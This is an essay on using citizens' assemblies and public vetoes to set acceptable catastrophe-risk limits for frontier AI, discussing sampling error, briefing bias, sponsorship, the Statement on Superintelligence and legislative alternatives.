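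Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) followed 12 jurors in Queensland considering the future of a road through a rainforest. The jurors' views changed mostly as they took in information, before the formal discussion. If that is typical, the briefing influences the result more than the debate does. Organizers could check by giving one group only the briefing, another group the briefing and the discussion, and a third group neither.

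Even a perfect test of knowledge would not show that someone had chosen the right level of risk. Suppose a woman joins the group willing to accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and leaves willing to accept one in 1,000. She may have learned something relevant, such as how many people might die waiting for new medicines, or a persuasive member may have worn her down. Her vote would look the same either way, so members should vote in secret and record their reasons.

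### Whether forty people can speak for everyone else

A random sample of 40 people gives only a rough idea of what a country thinks. If 30 of them support a limit, the share of similar citizens who would support it after the same process could, through chance alone, be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. The sample may also miss small minorities altogether. If a vulnerable group such as dialysis patients makes up 2% of the population, a random draw of 40 people has a 45% chance of including none of them (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). With 150 people, the chance falls to about 5%.

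Those figures are calculated as if the members were independent, but the members have all read the same briefing and listened to one another. One persuasive member or misleading chart could sway the whole assembly, however large it was. Holding several separate assemblies would be a better safeguard. If five of them chose limits between one in 50,000 and one in 200,000, we could be far more confident in the result than in one assembly's unanimous vote.

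People who agree to take part also differ from those who don't. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, organizers wrote to 30,000 households and about 1,750 people replied, roughly 6%. The organizers matched the final group to the population on concern about climate change as well as on age and education. An AI assembly could match its members on concern about AI, but they would still all be people willing to spend their weekends on politics.

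Practitioners have other ways to involve more people. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial in Camden, a London borough, in which over 1,200 residents said what mattered to them in social care. A group of 41 then discussed the subject, and the organizers took its ideas back to the wider population before the group reached its conclusions. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools can reduce the small-sample problem by summarizing contributions from far more people, though few of those people will have studied the question for eight days.

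The philosopher Cristina Lafont has raised a deeper objection. Members who change their minds after studying the evidence no longer hold the views of people who haven't studied it, so asking everyone else to accept their conclusions amounts to asking for blind deference. Landemore would replace elections with rule by citizens chosen by lot, and The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* similarly accuses her of "wringing the democracy out of" democracy.

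Referendums have occasionally tested how closely an assembly's views match those of voters, with mixed results. In 2017, 64% of an Irish assembly supported legal abortion without restriction as to reasons, and the following year 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban, a slightly different question. The match was much weaker in Canada. British Columbia's assembly voted 146 to 7 for a new electoral system, and 58% of voters supported it in 2005, short of the 60% required. Ontario's assembly voted 94 to 8 for a different system, but only 37% of voters supported it in 2007. Ontario's voters might have agreed if they had studied the proposal too, but a government that imposed the change on the assembly's authority would have overruled nearly two-thirds of those who voted.

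### Who writes the briefing

If information causes most of the change in participants' views, whoever writes the briefing has a great deal of power. That power could decide the outcome for AI, because small changes in wording already produce large changes in experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe. A briefing that quoted the highest estimates would probably lead to a strict limit, while one that listed the odds of other rare disasters might lead to a loose one. Some members of the French climate convention felt that experts were steering them, particularly when the experts' advice conflicted with their own priorities. Activists also lobbied members near the venue.

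Organizers can reduce the danger by having opposing sides approve the briefing together, publishing it, and letting assembly members call their own witnesses. They could also commission two briefings from rival teams and give each to a different assembly. If the two assemblies chose similar limits, critics would find it hard to attribute those limits to either briefing.

Company sponsorship is another difficulty because a sponsor that chooses the question can avoid the ones it doesn't want answered. Rose (2026), who worked on Meta's deliberative program and still supports such work, acknowledges in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that many early exercises were "nice to have" and easily kept separate from real decisions. Zhang wants public funders to pay for assemblies to keep them independent of corporate interests.

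In August 2026 Landemore proposed using AI companies' own chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months, with slower human deliberation to follow. She concedes that the chatbots' users may not represent humanity and that the models summarizing their views often have more extreme values than the average person. The following month, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) put more emphasis on independence. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and answers to neither AI companies nor national governments. They argue that outside evaluators can't reassure a company's rivals if the company engages the evaluators and sets the risk thresholds they apply. This argument is persuasive, although whoever paid for a global assembly would also have interests.

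Critics of deliberation also say it is too slow for AI. Ter-Minassian lists this among the arguments for leaving AI to experts, since regulators already lag behind the technology and some decisions can't wait. An assembly would be too slow if it spent three months on each model, but it could set one limit for many models, as nuclear regulators did for many plants, and revise it every two years. The 2026 blog post suggests a similar approach to emergencies, in which citizens decide in advance what officials may do and review afterwards whether they kept to it.

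### Requiring both scientists and the public to agree

The best-known proposal to give both specialists and the public a veto is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute issued in October 2025. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and calls for a ban on developing it. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should be lifted only if there is "broad" scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and "strong" public support. The signatories ranged from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, and more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on the statement.

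One signatory argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the gains. This is close to Hansson's complaint about unfair exchanges of risk, and it explains why the statement does not leave the question to scientists.

If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public still said no, the ban would stay in place. People might refuse because they distrust the companies, expect to lose their jobs or dislike a future in which machines outdo them at everything. The scientists' findings would not address those objections. But if people refused because of a false belief about the danger, the ban would delay medicines and people would die waiting for them. A deliberative process could help tell the two situations apart by showing whether people still refuse once they are well informed, in which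 case their refusal deserves more weight.

The ban would also stay if the public supported lifting it but scientists did not. Similarly, a patient can't make a surgeon perform an operation the surgeon thinks will be fatal. The case for refusing is stronger with AI, because the majority would also be endangering children, foreigners and everyone who voted against lifting the ban.

Two vetoes prevent more disasters than one, but they also block more safe systems. Suppose scientists would approve 10% of dangerous systems and 80% of safe ones, while the public would approve 30% and 60%. If their judgments were independent, 3% of dangerous systems (0.1 × 0.3) and 48% of safe ones (0.8 × 0.6) would pass both. In practice, much of the public would follow the scientists, so the second veto would catch fewer of their mistakes.

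The statement doesn't define "broad", "strong" or "safely", nor which public has to agree. The missing definition of "safely" matters most, because scientists can't agree that a system is safe without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Under the first condition, they would therefore make part of the decision that the second seems to reserve for the public. The conditions would work better if the public first set a maximum probability of catastrophe and scientists then judged whether the system was below it.

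It also matters how large a majority counts as "strong". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed. If those people never changed their minds and "strong" meant two-thirds, about 95% of everyone else would have to agree. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites the backers' claim that 64% of people support their position. That matches the size of the most cautious group in the institute's poll, but wanting proof of safety is different from wanting a public veto, so the figure is weak evidence about support for the second condition.

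### A legislature, an agency and an assembly

In the more familiar arrangement, an elected legislature sets the limit and an agency applies it. The two arrangements lead to different results when scientists and the public disagree.

| Situation | Statement on Superintelligence | Legislature and agency |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has decided yet | Development is illegal | Development is legal unless a law forbids it or requires a license |
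| Scientists think a system is safe and the public objects | The ban stays | The agency approves the system if it meets the limit, and opponents must change the law |
| Scientists think it is unsafe and the public wants it | The ban stays | The agency refuses until legislators loosen the limit |
| The decision turns out badly | No one in particular is accountable | Voters can remove the legislators who set the limit, if they survive |

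A legislature can weigh AI against everything else voters care about, its laws already bind companies, and it can act without waiting for nearly everyone to agree. But legislators often misjudge public opinion, and they may avoid blame by passing a vague law that leaves the agency to set the numerical risk limit.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving an assembly a more permanent role. A hundred Americans chosen by lot would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three sets of principles for AI models, and a company would have to adopt one of them to win certain federal contracts. A government center would evaluate how models trained on the principles performed. The assembly would have real power, but only over companies that wanted the contracts, and it would decide how models should behave without setting a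 limit on risk.

An assembly could instead work for the legislature. Parliament would ask it for a specific limit and promise beforehand to vote on that limit as written within six months, and to publish its reasons if it chose a different one. An agency with its own technical staff would then test models against the limit Parliament passed. This arrangement would be roughly L2 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale if the assembly's limit took effect unless Parliament voted it down, and L1 otherwise. Parliament should keep that vote because the assembly disbands afterward, and voters need someone they can remove from office if the limit turns out to be wrong.
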